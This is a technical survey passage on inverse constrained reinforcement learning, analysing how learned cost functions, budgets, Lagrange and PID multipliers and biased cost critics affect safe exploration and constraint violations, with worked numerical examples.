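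The conclusion can hold even when neither tube contains the other. If the demonstrating car brakes well but steers badly, its tube may include states from which a car with better steering but worse brakes could swerve to safety. Errors in ĉ can have the same effect by forbidding states outside both tubes.

### What this implies for exploration

Those results concern the best policy under a given constraint, not the training run that searches for it. Qadri and colleagues briefly discussed training in an earlier version of the paper, where they wrote that a constraint learned on an agile system is too small for a non-agile one, so the robot will probably enter unsafe regions during exploration. They reported no violation counts, so what follows is an inference from the theory.

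Take the weakly braked car, which needs 50 metres at 20 m/s, and let it explore under three different constraints.

| ĉ learned on | Cost begins at | Position when the cost begins |
|---|---|---|
| A car that stops instantly | 0 m | The car is hitting the tree |
| The same weakly braked car | 50 m | The car has just lost its chance to stop |
| A car that brakes at 2 m/s² | 100 m | The car has 50 m left before it must brake |

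With the first constraint, the agent incurs a cost only when it crashes, not when it drives too close too fast, so it has to crash during training to find the edge of its own tube. The same transfer does no harm to the finished policy. The 25-metre constraint from the third transfer case has a similar problem, since its cost begins 25 metres too late.

A constraint that matches the car's own tube begins earlier, but it does not save that run, because a car inside the tube will by definition fail, at least under the worst disturbance. The earlier signal still lets a simulator end the run before the crash, and it places the penalty right after the action that caused it. Only the third constraint gives a signal while braking still works. Its over-conservatism lowers the finished policy's reward but provides a safety margin during training.

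The delay also affects how large the penalty has to be. Thomas and colleagues consider an agent that receives a penalty C at every step after failing. If failure comes at most H steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one as long as

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.73 for 100 steps and 151 for 500. Massiani and colleagues likewise find that when only the failure set has a cost, the penalty needed grows exponentially with the length of the longest path from the point of no return to failure, and that starting the cost earlier can reduce it. In a Lagrangian learner, λ acts as this penalty. Since λ rises in small steps from a low value, an agent whose cost starts late will probably crash more often before λ is large enough.

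Still, a tube-like cost is not enough for safe exploration. Even when ĉ is perfect, an agent without a model of its environment usually has to enter the tube before it observes the cost.

### Recovering the obstacle itself

If ĉ marked only the tree, engineers could compute the right tube for each new car. Qadri and colleagues propose learning constraints from several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states forbidden for every system. Every tube contains F, so their overlap does too. But if the tubes are nested, the overlap is the smallest tube, and the other systems add nothing. The proposal works best when one system is very agile or when the systems have different weaknesses, such as poor brakes in one and poor steering in another. They also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics instead of from raw states.

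Other methods use known dynamics to separate the obstacle from the tube. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the expert's route is optimal or close to it. Any trajectory that does better on the expert's objective, obeys the dynamics and control limits, and connects the same start and goal must then break the unknown constraint somewhere. The method samples many of these better trajectories, divides the constraint space into cells, and looks for a labelling in which no demonstrated cell is unsafe and every better trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell. A better trajectory that passes through the tube also hits the obstacle, so the obstacle's cells are enough to explain it and the method need not mark the states leading up to them. Chou and colleagues show that the method can recover a guaranteed subset of the true constraint and that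 it generalises across dynamics, but it needs to know the dynamics and may leave part of the obstacle unmarked.

A single action can reveal an obstacle if the observer knows enough about how the agent chose it. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026), two robots carry furniture and only one knows about an obstacle. That robot runs a safety filter, which changes a planned action as little as possible to make it safe. The direction of the change gives the direction of the obstacle. The filter's safety condition then becomes a quadratic equation for the obstacle's distance, with exactly one positive solution. To infer this, the second robot has to know the planned action, the dynamics, the form of the filter and the obstacle's size and shape. ICRL usually has only a simulator of the dynamics.

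### Using the tube as a safety filter

For a controller that stays on the same system, the tube is more useful than the obstacle, because its edge is the last point at which intervening still works. Yang and Sibai apply this in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, published in October 2025. A control barrier function B gives each state a number, positive where the system is safe and negative where it is not. At every state, some available action must satisfy

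dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(B) = B, then B may fall at a rate of at most 2 when it equals 2, at most 0.1 when it equals 0.1, and not at all when it reaches zero. A system that obeys the condition can't leave the safe set. A filter checks each action proposed by a reference controller, which knows the task but ignores safety, and replaces it with the nearest action that meets the condition.

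The set of states outside the BRT is the largest one in which a system can stay safe forever, so an ideal ĉ provides the labels for training B. The method alternates between B and ĉ:

1. Run the reference controller from random starts, and label each visited state as unsafe if ĉ is at least δ, a chosen threshold.
2. Train a neural network B to be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, and to satisfy the condition above on safe transitions.
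3. Run the reference controller again with B as a filter, then adjust ĉ to separate these filtered runs from the expert's.

The filter replaces the constrained reinforcement learning in the inner loop. As a shortcut, Yang and Sibai search a grid of possible actions during the early rounds and train B only in the last one. Because B is a neural network, the condition is not guaranteed to hold everywhere.

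They compared the method with a filter trained on true safety labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the expert's data as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Task | Labels from ĉ | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
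| Dubins car | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

Yang and Sibai describe the learned labels as comparable to true ones. That is fair for the pendulum and roughly fair for the car and the point robot, but the quadrotor crashed more than ten times as often with learned labels. Part of the gap comes from the shortcut. Without it, quadrotor collisions fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%, though training took about a quarter longer. Sparse coverage of the quadrotor's states may explain some of the rest, since the researchers collected only 60 demonstrations for its six state variables, compared with 100 for the car's three.

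The pendulum gives the theorem some further support, since ĉ correctly labelled most of the failure states as unsafe, along with the states that lead to failure. The point robot can stop anywhere, so its tube is just the obstacle, which ĉ identified correctly. But ĉ also labelled areas far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the expert's trajectories were concentrated around it. Yang and Sibai expected this, since ICRL also penalises safe states that only the learner visits.

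The results also depend heavily on δ. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for the point robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum, and they recommend trying values between 0 and 1 on validation data. If that validation counts collisions, it requires a definition of collision, but the method is meant for cases where the failure set is hard to specify.

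## How does a constrained learner behave when the cost is an estimate?

Yang and Sibai's filter uses a threshold to turn ĉ into a yes-or-no label. A Lagrangian learner instead adds up the graded values of ĉ and compares the total with a budget. This is straightforward with a hand-written cost, which is normally exactly zero wherever behaviour is allowed. A classifier's output is almost never zero, and this causes problems even if ĉ is frozen and ranks every state correctly.

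### Choosing a budget

The output of a sigmoid classifier lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose such a classifier assigns a learned cost of 0.9 to a run across the lion's bridge and 0.1 to a run across the upper one. A budget below 0.1 rules out both routes, and any budget above 0.1 lets the agent cross the lion's bridge in some of its runs. With a budget of α = 0.2, the agent may do so in a share p of its runs as long as 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) ≤ 0.2, which allows p up to 12.5%. The hard constraint has become soft, to a degree that depends on the gap between the budget and the learned cost of the best safe route, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

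Anwar and colleagues list a budget of 0.0 in their settings, which puts every policy over budget. The plain multiplier update therefore raises λ every time, even if the agent already behaves exactly like the expert. As λ grows, reward matters less and the agent drifts towards whichever route has the lowest learned cost, so the result depends partly on how long training runs.

They argue in their appendix that the soft problem still produces the hard-constrained policy. The proof sets λ to zero for trajectories within budget and lets it go to infinity for those over budget. But the learner has a single λ for all trajectories, and the constraint applies to their average. With one finite λ and an entropy bonus, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β(reward − λ · learned cost)), so high-cost trajectories become rare but never impossible. In the earlier bridge example, with rewards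 of −10 and −12, β = 1 and no other routes, the agent crosses the lion's bridge in 12% of runs at λ = 5 and in 0.25% at λ = 10.

### Adding costs or multiplying scores

The cost of a whole run can be a sum of step costs, Σ(1 − ζ), or a product-based cost, 1 − ∏ζ. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note that the sum lets an agent recover from a bad move as long as the total stays within budget, whereas the product is stricter about each step.

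| Run of 200 steps | Sum | Product-based cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every step scores 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| One step scores 0.01, the rest 0.9999 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Two steps score 0.01, the rest 0.9999 | 2.00 | 0.9999 |

Neither total works well for the first run. Every step is almost certainly fine, yet the sum gives the run the same cost as one with two near-certain violations. The product ranks it as the safest of the three, but a cost of 0.87 is still far over any small budget, so the run counts as infeasible.

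The product-based cost can also be written as a sum:

1 − ∏ζ = Σ (1 − ζₜ) · (product of the scores before step t)

Each step's cost is weighted by the combined score of the steps before it. After one step with a score of 0.01, all later costs count for at most 1% of their normal weight, so an agent that has entered a forbidden area gains almost nothing by leaving. With a plain sum, every extra step in the forbidden area still adds to the total cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros similarly argue that punishing the run as a whole prevents the agent from recovering safety at a later step.

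Multiplying the per-step probabilities also assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. If all 200 steps cross the same kind of ground, and the classifier assigns a 99% probability that this ground is safe, the run is about 99% likely to be safe, not the 13% that multiplying gives. Both figures assume that the classifier's scores are probabilities of safety, which they may not be, because it learned to separate the expert's steps from the learner's.

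Anwar and colleagues use the product in their equations. However, their settings include a separate network that estimates future cost with a discount factor of 0.99. Such a network is usually used with a sum of step costs, so their program probably computes a sum instead. This makes no difference for the first run in the table, because a sum discounted at 0.99 also comes to 0.87.

### The scale of the cost, and what happens on a new task

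A budget of 25 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the cost. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) point out that multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive number gives an equivalent constraint, so they fix the budget in advance and learn only the cost. This loses no generality if the learned cost function can take any value, but a sigmoid's output is always below 1. Its undiscounted total over 200 steps is therefore always below 200, and a budget of 300 would forbid nothing.

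Rescaling the cost and budget together leaves the best policy unchanged but alters training. If both are ten times larger, the excess over the budget is ten times larger, and so is each rise in λ. Since λ multiplies a cost that is also ten times larger, the penalty grows 100 times as fast. When an ICRL update makes its network's outputs larger or smaller, it therefore also changes the multiplier's effective learning rate.

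While demonstrations are available, they can be used to set the scale of the estimated cost relative to the budget. Gaurav and colleagues adjust the cost so that the expert's total stays within a fixed budget. Kim and colleagues instead set the budget to the expert's total under the current ĉ. Early in training, that total can be too low for any policy to learn anything under it, so they add a buffer to the budget and shrink it to zero over the run. They list cost limits of 20 for the speed-limit task and 100 for the position task in their settings.

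A frozen constraint on a new task has no such anchor. Suppose ĉ is 0.01 per step on safe ground. On the original task the expert takes 200 steps, so its total cost is 2, and the designer sets α = 2. If a new task takes 600 steps, even a perfectly safe run has a total cost of 6, so no policy is feasible and λ grows without bound. If a new task takes only 50 steps, a safe run has a total cost of 0.5. The remaining 1.5 lets the agent step onto a square with a learned cost of 0.99 on every run without exceeding the budget, so the constraint is too lenient. Both problems occur even though ĉ is equally accurate on the two tasks.

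Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the right cost limit for a novel task is unclear. Their theory uses a limit of zero, which requires assuming that experts meet this limit on average under the true constraint and that every candidate constraint leaves at least one feasible policy. The second assumption is reasonable when costs can be negative, as in their formal setup. It fails for the networks in their experiments if the outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, never reach zero. A designer could round small costs down to zero, but would then have to choose a rounding threshold instead of a cost limit.

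### How the multiplier overshoots

Even with a sensible budget, the multiplier λ takes time to settle, and a toy model shows why it tends to overshoot. Suppose the budget is 25 and the policy's current cost is 40. The cost holds steady at λ = 1, falls by 10 per update for each unit of λ above 1, and rises by 10 per update for each unit below 1. The multiplier starts at 1 and has a step size of 0.01.

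| Update | Cost, ordinary multiplier | Cost, with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 27 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 23 | 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 25 |

With the ordinary update, the multiplier λ rises while cost is over budget. It peaks at 1.48 around update 5, when cost is nearly back to 25, and this high value pushes cost down to 10. λ then falls while cost is under budget and drops below 1. By update 20 the policy is as far over budget as it was at the start, and in this model the cycle repeats forever.

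The second column adds a term that depends on the current excess. Kim and colleagues use a fuller version, the PID multiplier (proportional, integral, derivative), which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020. With e for the current excess J(π, ĉ) − α, the usual form is

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of all past e) + K_D · (latest change in e))

The integral term is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the budget and removes the increase as soon as cost is back within it, so less of the penalty remains to cause an overshoot. The derivative term raises the penalty while cost is climbing. Kim and colleagues set the proportional gain to 0.05, the integral gain to 0.0005 and the derivative gain to 0.1, so a unit of excess cost immediately raises the penalty 100 times as much through the proportional term as through the integral term.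 The toy model uses their proportional gain.

Oscillation also makes it unclear which policy to keep. Kim and colleagues' pseudocode returns a uniform mixture of all the policies trained, so the agent picks one at random for each run. In the toy example, the mixture has an average cost of about 25 and meets the budget, even though roughly half of its policies exceed it. Meeting the budget on average is acceptable for an energy allowance but not for avoiding a lion, where a single violation can be fatal. Keeping only the last policy makes the result depend on when training stops. In the example, the cost is 10 if training stops at update 10 and 40 if it stops at update 20.

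The starting value and learning rate of λ also matter. Anwar and colleagues started λ at 1.0 with a learning rate of 0.1 for their grid, the simulated robot HalfCheetah and the point robot, but at 0.1 with a learning rate of 1.0 for both versions of Ant. They don't report what happened with other values. In a larger comparison, Papadopoulos and Vouros ran ICRL under two sets of hyperparameters on a navigation task in which a point robot must reach goals without touching hazards. The average reward was 23.2 with one set and −0.5 with the other. This gives some idea of how much settings can matter in general, but the two sets differ in more than the multiplier, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

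### Starting from a copy of the expert

Kim and colleagues also begin each inner loop with behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to copy the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. They do this to reduce the interaction needed. It probably also reduces early violations, because their multiplier starts at zero and an untrained policy would spend its first updates maximising reward with no penalty.

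The saving in computation is substantial. The speed-limit expert trained for 50 epochs of 20,000 steps under the true cost, but each inner loop on that task lasts only 10 epochs. On the position task, the expert trained for 100 epochs and each inner loop lasts 50. These loops may well be too short for λ to settle, whereas the theory assumes that every constrained problem is solved exactly.

Kim and colleagues also give the policy the current value of the constraint function as an input, which they describe as crucial for successful training. During cloning they set that input to zero so that the policy doesn't learn to rely on it from the expert's data. After cloning, errors in ĉ reach the policy through both the penalty and this input.

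### What the multiplier cannot correct

Even a perfectly tuned multiplier λ responds only to the learned cost ĉ. If ĉ is zero on a dangerous state, the penalty λĉ is zero there for every value of λ.

Raising the multiplier λ on the learned cost can make the agent less safe. Suppose a safe route has a reward of 10 but a learned cost of 0.3 because the expert rarely used it, and a dangerous route has a reward of 9 but a learned cost of only 0.02. With λ = 0 the agent takes the safe route. With λ = 5 the safe route is worth 8.5 and the dangerous one 8.9, so the agent takes the dangerous one. The switch happens at λ ≈ 3.6. If the budget is below 0.3, the multiplier will keep rising until the agent switches, and the agent will then satisfy the learned constraint on the dangerous route.

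In the point-robot task, a learned constraint made no visible difference. The human demonstrators had a true cost of zero. Papadopoulos and Vouros found that, in the setting with the higher reward of the two, ICRL had an average true cost of 62.6 per episode and a reward of 23.2. Ordinary PPO, which ignores safety, had a cost of 61.0 and a reward of 23.6. A variant that infers a distribution over constraints did no better, with a cost of 63.0.

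These numbers aren't enough to tell what went wrong. If the learned cost was within budget, ĉ missed the hazards and no change to the multiplier would have helped. If the learned cost was over budget, the learner failed to satisfy the constraint, though ĉ may have marked the hazards correctly. Reporting J(π, ĉ) next to J(π, c\*) would separate the two cases, but the published tables give only the true cost.

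### Other ways to use a learned cost

Constrained policy optimisation, by Achiam and colleagues, has no slowly adapting multiplier. At each update it solves a small problem analytically to find the best policy that is close to the current one and satisfies the constraint. That should remove much of the delay. The constraint still uses the estimated cost ĉ, so the blind spots in ĉ remain.

Anwar and colleagues' GAIL-based baseline has no budget or multiplier. It trains on the reward r + log ζ, where ζ is the step's score. In practice the score never reaches zero, so the penalty is always finite, although in principle a forbidden step would score zero and the infinite penalty would make the constraint hard. The penalty is 0.01 for a score of 0.99, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 4.6 for a score of 0.01. Its weight relative to the reward is fixed, so the size of the reward matters. In their grid,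 a tile with a dollar sign gives a reward of 3, so stepping onto one is still worthwhile unless its score is below about 0.05. The baseline did as well as their Lagrangian method on the tasks where the constraint was learned and fell behind only on transfer.

Gaurav and colleagues use a penalty method because Lagrangian training oscillates. Their policy step first lowers the learned cost until the policy is within budget, then improves reward without a penalty, and repeats the two phases. This removes the Lagrange multiplier λ from the policy step, but the policy can drift over budget during each reward phase. The oscillation they demonstrate occurs in the step that adjusts the constraint, so it is weak evidence that their policy training needed a different method.

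**Blending reward and safety.** SafeQIL, the method Papadopoulos and Vouros propose, combines the task reward with a safety penalty instead of solving a constrained problem. It weights the reward by φ, the probability that a state resembles the demonstrated ones, and weights a penalty of log φ by 1 − φ. A step with a reward of 10 and φ = 0.5 then counts for about 4.7. Under the log-penalty, a score of 0.5 would leave 9.3 of that reward, so a large reward outweighs a low score much more easily than in SafeQIL. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of an unfamiliar state at that of a matched demonstrated state.

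On the point-robot task, SafeQIL had a true cost of 34.2, compared with 49.2 for its unconstrained base algorithm, but its reward was only 5.3, compared with 27.5. Pure imitation with a GAIL-style reward had a cost of 44.8 and a reward of 7.2. The human demonstrators earned a reward of 11.4 at zero cost, so both SafeQIL and pure imitation were less safe and less effective than the people they learned from.

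### When the constrained inner loop can be dropped

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the Lagrangian inner loop is often unnecessary. ICRL searches over a cost c and a multiplier λ, but the policy depends only on their product, λc. A network that can represent λc directly can learn the right penalty without a separate multiplier. Their Theorem 4.1 requires the class of cost functions to be a convex cone, which implies that if it contains c, it also contains λc for every λ ≥ 0. The problem then reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, except that one part of the reward, r, is already known.

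A sigmoid fails this condition because it cannot output 4.5, which is five times 0.9. Hugessen and colleagues replace it with an output that has no upper limit. But a cone is unbounded, so the guarantees that Kim and colleagues proved for bounded cost classes no longer apply. Hugessen and colleagues argue that large neural networks rarely satisfy the conditions for those guarantees anyway.

Their full version adds three things:

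- **A penalty on the expert's learned cost.** It keeps the cost near zero on demonstrated states and, unlike Anwar and colleagues' regulariser, lets it grow freely elsewhere.
- **Two critics.** One network estimates future reward and the other future learned cost. Only the second has to keep up with changes in ĉ.
- **Periodic resets.** Resetting the last layer of the cost critic helps it to adapt to the latest constraint.

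The experiments tested the method on five simulated robots from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, with five training runs on each. The full version earned significantly more reward before the first violation than the benchmark's implementation of the Lagrangian method on all four summary statistics, and its violation rate was significantly lower on three. Most of the gain in reward over the basic version of the method came from the penalty on the expert's cost. The critics and resets helped a little when combined but not separately.

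The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Lagrange multiplier, because Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic while the Lagrangian baseline used PPO. When they rebuilt the baseline with soft actor-critic, it performed worse than the published PPO version, so they had no strong Lagrangian baseline that used the same algorithm. Results also varied widely between training runs. They conclude that the simpler method can compete with ICRL but don't claim it is better in all cases, which is a fair reading of their data.

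Yue and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason why the simpler method might learn faster. To decide whether an action needs a cost, ICRL must estimate whether the action would earn more than the expert's choice, and the simpler method can skip this step. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on the number of samples it needs is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The bounds for both methods are upper limits under uniform sampling, so the true difference may be much smaller. In the paper's four gridworlds, the simpler method converged sooner on the original task.

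However, as in the earlier example with two paths, a fixed penalty can be too small for a new task. When Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made movement less predictable, agents with the old penalty became unsafe. To allow for this, Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the learned function as a constraint on any new task and fitting a new multiplier, so their method removes the constrained learner only from the inference stage. The designer also has no budget to carry over, because the original task never used one.

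Yue and colleagues prove that under hard constraints, a learned cost, unlike a fixed penalty, keeps the agent out of the forbidden pairs that the two tasks share. They concede that this guarantee does not hold under soft constraints, although the learned cost is still more robust to changes in reward than a fixed penalty. A sigmoid classifier with a positive budget always gives a soft constraint.

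## How do errors in the constraint and in the policy compound?

A constrained learner can exceed the true budget because it is still over budget under the learned cost ĉ, or because ĉ is too low in the places it visits. Adding and subtracting J(π, ĉ) separates these two causes:

J(π, c\*) − α = [J(π, ĉ) − α] + [J(π, c\*) − J(π, ĉ)]

The first bracket is the optimisation residual, the only part to which the multiplier λ responds. The second is the estimation error. In terms of the occupancy measure, it equals

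J(π, c\*) − J(π, ĉ) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) · (c\*(s, a) − ĉ(s, a)) / (1 − γ)

Errors are weighted by the learner's occupancy, not the expert's. An error in one small region therefore matters a great deal if the learner spends most of its time there, and errors the learner never encounters do no harm.

### How far the error can grow

The demonstrations show at best how accurate ĉ is near the expert's path. Let ε be the mean absolute error there, weighted by the expert's occupancy, and let C be the largest possible cost of a state-action pair. The total variation distance, TV, is the share of occupancy that would have to move to turn the expert's occupancy into the learner's. It equals half the sum of |ρ_π − ρ_E|. If true and learned costs both lie between 0 and C, moving occupancy raises the average error by at most C per unit moved, so

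J(π, c\*) − J(π, ĉ) ≤ (ε + C · TV) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 if the learner goes exactly where the expert goes (a TV of 0), 2 at a TV of 0.01, and 11 at a TV of 0.1.

Under a hard constraint, the expert's state-action pairs all have a true cost of zero, so ĉ can only be too high on them. Those errors make the agent cautious rather than unsafe, and the bound on hidden cost drops to C · TV / (1 − γ), from 11 to 10 in the last case. All of the hidden cost then comes from state-action pairs the expert avoided or ignored, where even perfect accuracy on the demonstrations offers no protection.

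A small error in the policy can produce a large TV between the learner's occupancy and the expert's. If their action probabilities differ by an average TV of δ in the states the expert visits, the TV between their occupancies is at most δ / (1 − γ). This follows from an inequality for constrained policy optimisation that *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses in one of its proofs. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1, which is enough to raise the earlier bound from 1 to 11. For example, a car that has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and never gets back on, spends about 9% of its discounted time off the road. At this γ, the per-step error is multiplied by up to 100 in the occupancy, and by 100 again in the total cost.

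This is a worst case, in which everything outside the demonstrations has the maximum true cost and a learned cost of zero. If ĉ is high there, the estimation error is negative, so the agent's true cost is lower than its measured cost. Yue and colleagues bound the error in ĉ, then analyse the difference between the optimal policies under the true and estimated costs.

### Three routes

A small example shows both kinds of estimation error at once. The budget is 0.1, and the costs are totals for a whole run.

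| Route | Reward | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the expert demonstrated | 6 | 0 | 0.02 |
| B, safe but never demonstrated | 8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C, unsafe and never sampled | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |

An expert who maximised reward on this task would have taken B. The example therefore works only if the expert did not know about B, or if the constraint was learned on an earlier task where A gave the highest reward. Earlier learners tried B and the expert did not, so the classifier raised B's cost. Nobody tried C, so the network extrapolated its learned cost of 0.05 without any data on C.

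The learner takes C, which has the highest reward and is within the learned budget. The optimisation residual is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 and the estimation error is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, which sum to the true excess of 0.9. Because the residual is negative, the multiplier λ falls to zero, and from then on the agent trains on reward alone. Its measured cost is within the budget, so it does not reveal the violation. ĉ also forbids B, even though B is safe and has a higher reward than the demonstrated route.

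If the constraint is still changing, the learner's visits to C correct that mistake. Suppose the next update raises the learned cost of C to 0.9. The best policy within budget now takes A in about 91% of runs and C in the other 9%. The error on B remains. The learner avoids B, so its new trajectories contain no evidence about it. If the learner did return, its visits would raise the learned cost of B further, because the expert still doesn't go there.

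### Why training finds the underestimates

The learner ends up on the one route with a badly underestimated cost because it searches for high reward within budget, which steers it toward routes whose cost is underestimated and away from those whose cost is overestimated. Even if the errors in ĉ average to zero over all routes, they don't over the routes the learner chooses.

The risk of a violation also grows with the number of unsafe routes that earn more reward than the safe ones. Suppose ĉ wrongly places each unsafe route within budget with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. With one such higher-reward route, the chance of a mistake is 2%. With 50, the chance that ĉ misclassifies at least one is 64%, and with 200 it is 98%. A learner that searches thoroughly will find a misclassified route and take it in every run, so a classifier that is wrong about 2% of unsafe routes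 can produce a policy that is unsafe all of the time. In a real network, the errors are not independent. They tend to occur together on similar routes, so the misclassified routes form fewer but larger groups.

A better optimiser can therefore produce a less safe policy, especially under a frozen constraint, where no later update closes the gap.

The same problem affects learned rewards. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes the usual two steps of training a reward model to a low expected error on its training distribution, then optimising a policy against the model's output. The policy can leave that distribution, just as a constrained learner can leave the demonstrations.

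*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which deals with learning from a fixed dataset, points out that errors in predicted reward do no damage as long as the ranking of actions stays right. A cost, however, has to be right in absolute terms because the learner compares it with a budget. If two routes have true costs of 0.15 and 0.3, and the learned cost is half the true one, the ranking is intact but the first route appears to meet a budget of 0.1.

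### The critic's error

Most constrained learners also rely on a critic, a network that predicts the total future cost of an action. The policy's updates use these predictions, which may differ from the total that ĉ actually assigns. With Ĵ for the critic's estimate of J(π, ĉ), the decomposition gains a term:

J(π, c\*) − α = [Ĵ − α] + [J(π, ĉ) − Ĵ] + [J(π, c\*) − J(π, ĉ)]

Suppose the budget is 25, the critic predicts a cost of 20, the policy's actual cost under the learned constraint is 32, and its true cost is 40. The terms are −5 (the critic's prediction minus the budget), 12 (the critic's error) and 8 (the learned constraint's error), so the true cost exceeds the budget by 15 even though the critic's prediction is within it. If the multiplier λ is updated using totals measured over sampled runs, it will rise because 32 exceeds 25, but the policy still depends on the critic to identify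 which actions caused the cost.

Gao and colleagues argue that critics systematically predict too little cost. In methods based on Q-learning, a learner that is over budget updates its estimates using the lowest predicted cost among the next actions. The minimum of several noisy estimates is on average below the true minimum:

E[min over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) + noise)] ≤ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

If two actions both have a future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With five actions, the lowest estimate averages about 8.1. The lowest estimate then becomes part of the target for the previous state, so the bias spreads backwards through the run. At γ = 0.99, a constant bias at every step can build up to 99 times its size.

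Learners with a separate policy network do not take an explicit minimum, but when they are over budget they move the policy towards actions with low predicted cost, which has a similar effect. The formal argument for this case assumes that the critic does not, on average, overestimate the cost of the policy that the true costs would have produced. Compared with that policy, the one that the critic's own estimates produce has a lower predicted cost but a higher true cost, so the critic must underestimate its true cost.

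To test this, Gao and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They plotted predicted minus true cost and found that the critic consistently underestimated cost throughout training in both constrained policy optimisation and the PID Lagrangian method. Both methods received the true cost from the environment, so this bias adds to any error in ĉ. It could also explain part of the overshoot that otherwise looks like slow adaptation of the multiplier λ.

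Their remedy, MICE, remembers unsafe states from the previous policy's runs and adds an extra cost near them. The extra cost depends on the distance l from the current state to the ten nearest remembered ones, in a compressed version of the state:

extra cost = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

Before normalisation, this is 3.2 if all ten match the current state exactly, 0.95 if all are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if all are at a distance of 1. A weight on the extra cost goes up when the critic's predictions have been too low and down when they have been too high.

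The main experiments cover four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with 10 million training steps, six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE kept average cost within the cost limit throughout training on the speed-limit tasks and greatly reduced violations on the navigation tasks at a similar reward. Its critic's bias was close to zero. Taking the higher of two critics' predictions, another common correction, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

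MICE does more than make the agent generally cautious. When Gao and colleagues replaced its extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, performance fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is weaker than its experimental results. It bounds the true cost after one update by the limit, minus the extra cost, plus a slack term. With the listed trust region of 0.01 and discount factor of 0.99, the slack is 1,400 times the largest average change in cost that the new policy causes in any state, so the bound guarantees very little when the limit is 25.

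MICE would also need changes to work with a learned constraint, because it stores every state with a positive cost in its memory, and a sigmoid gives every state a positive cost. For noisy costs, Gao and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected total cost exceeds a threshold. That would help with random errors, but a dangerous state where ĉ is consistently near zero would still never enter the memory.

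*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* provides similar evidence from learners that reuse data from older policies. It attributes their violations to biased estimates of cumulative cost and to exploration that ignores cost.

During ICRL, the critic can also underestimate costs because it lags behind constraint updates. When an update raises the learned cost of route C from 0.05 to 0.9, the critic still predicts roughly 0.05 until it has trained on the new constraint. Updates tend to raise costs on routes the learner has just taken, so an out-of-date critic is most likely to underestimate the costs of those routes.

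As a policy becomes safer, predicting which states are safe can also become harder. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) study functions that predict whether a state is safe in the long run. They prove that the bound on such a function's error grows as the share of violating samples falls. Over 10,000 training steps, a policy that violates the constraint 5% of the time produces 500 violating samples, while one that violates it 0.1% of the time produces 10. With fewer violating samples, the estimate gets worse, and the policy can become unsafe again.

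### How the two updates disturb each other

The constraint update of Anwar and colleagues compares the expert with a policy that the inner loop has fully trained under the current ĉ. If the inner loop stops early, the comparison uses the wrong trajectories. In the lion example, the lower bridge has a reward of −10, the upper bridge −12 and the harmless detour −20. With β = 1 and no constraint yet, a fully trained policy would choose routes very differently from one that still picks at random.

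| Route | Expert | Fully trained | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bridge | 0% | 88% | 33% |
| Upper bridge | 100% | 12% | 33% |
| Detour | 0% | 0.004% | 33% |

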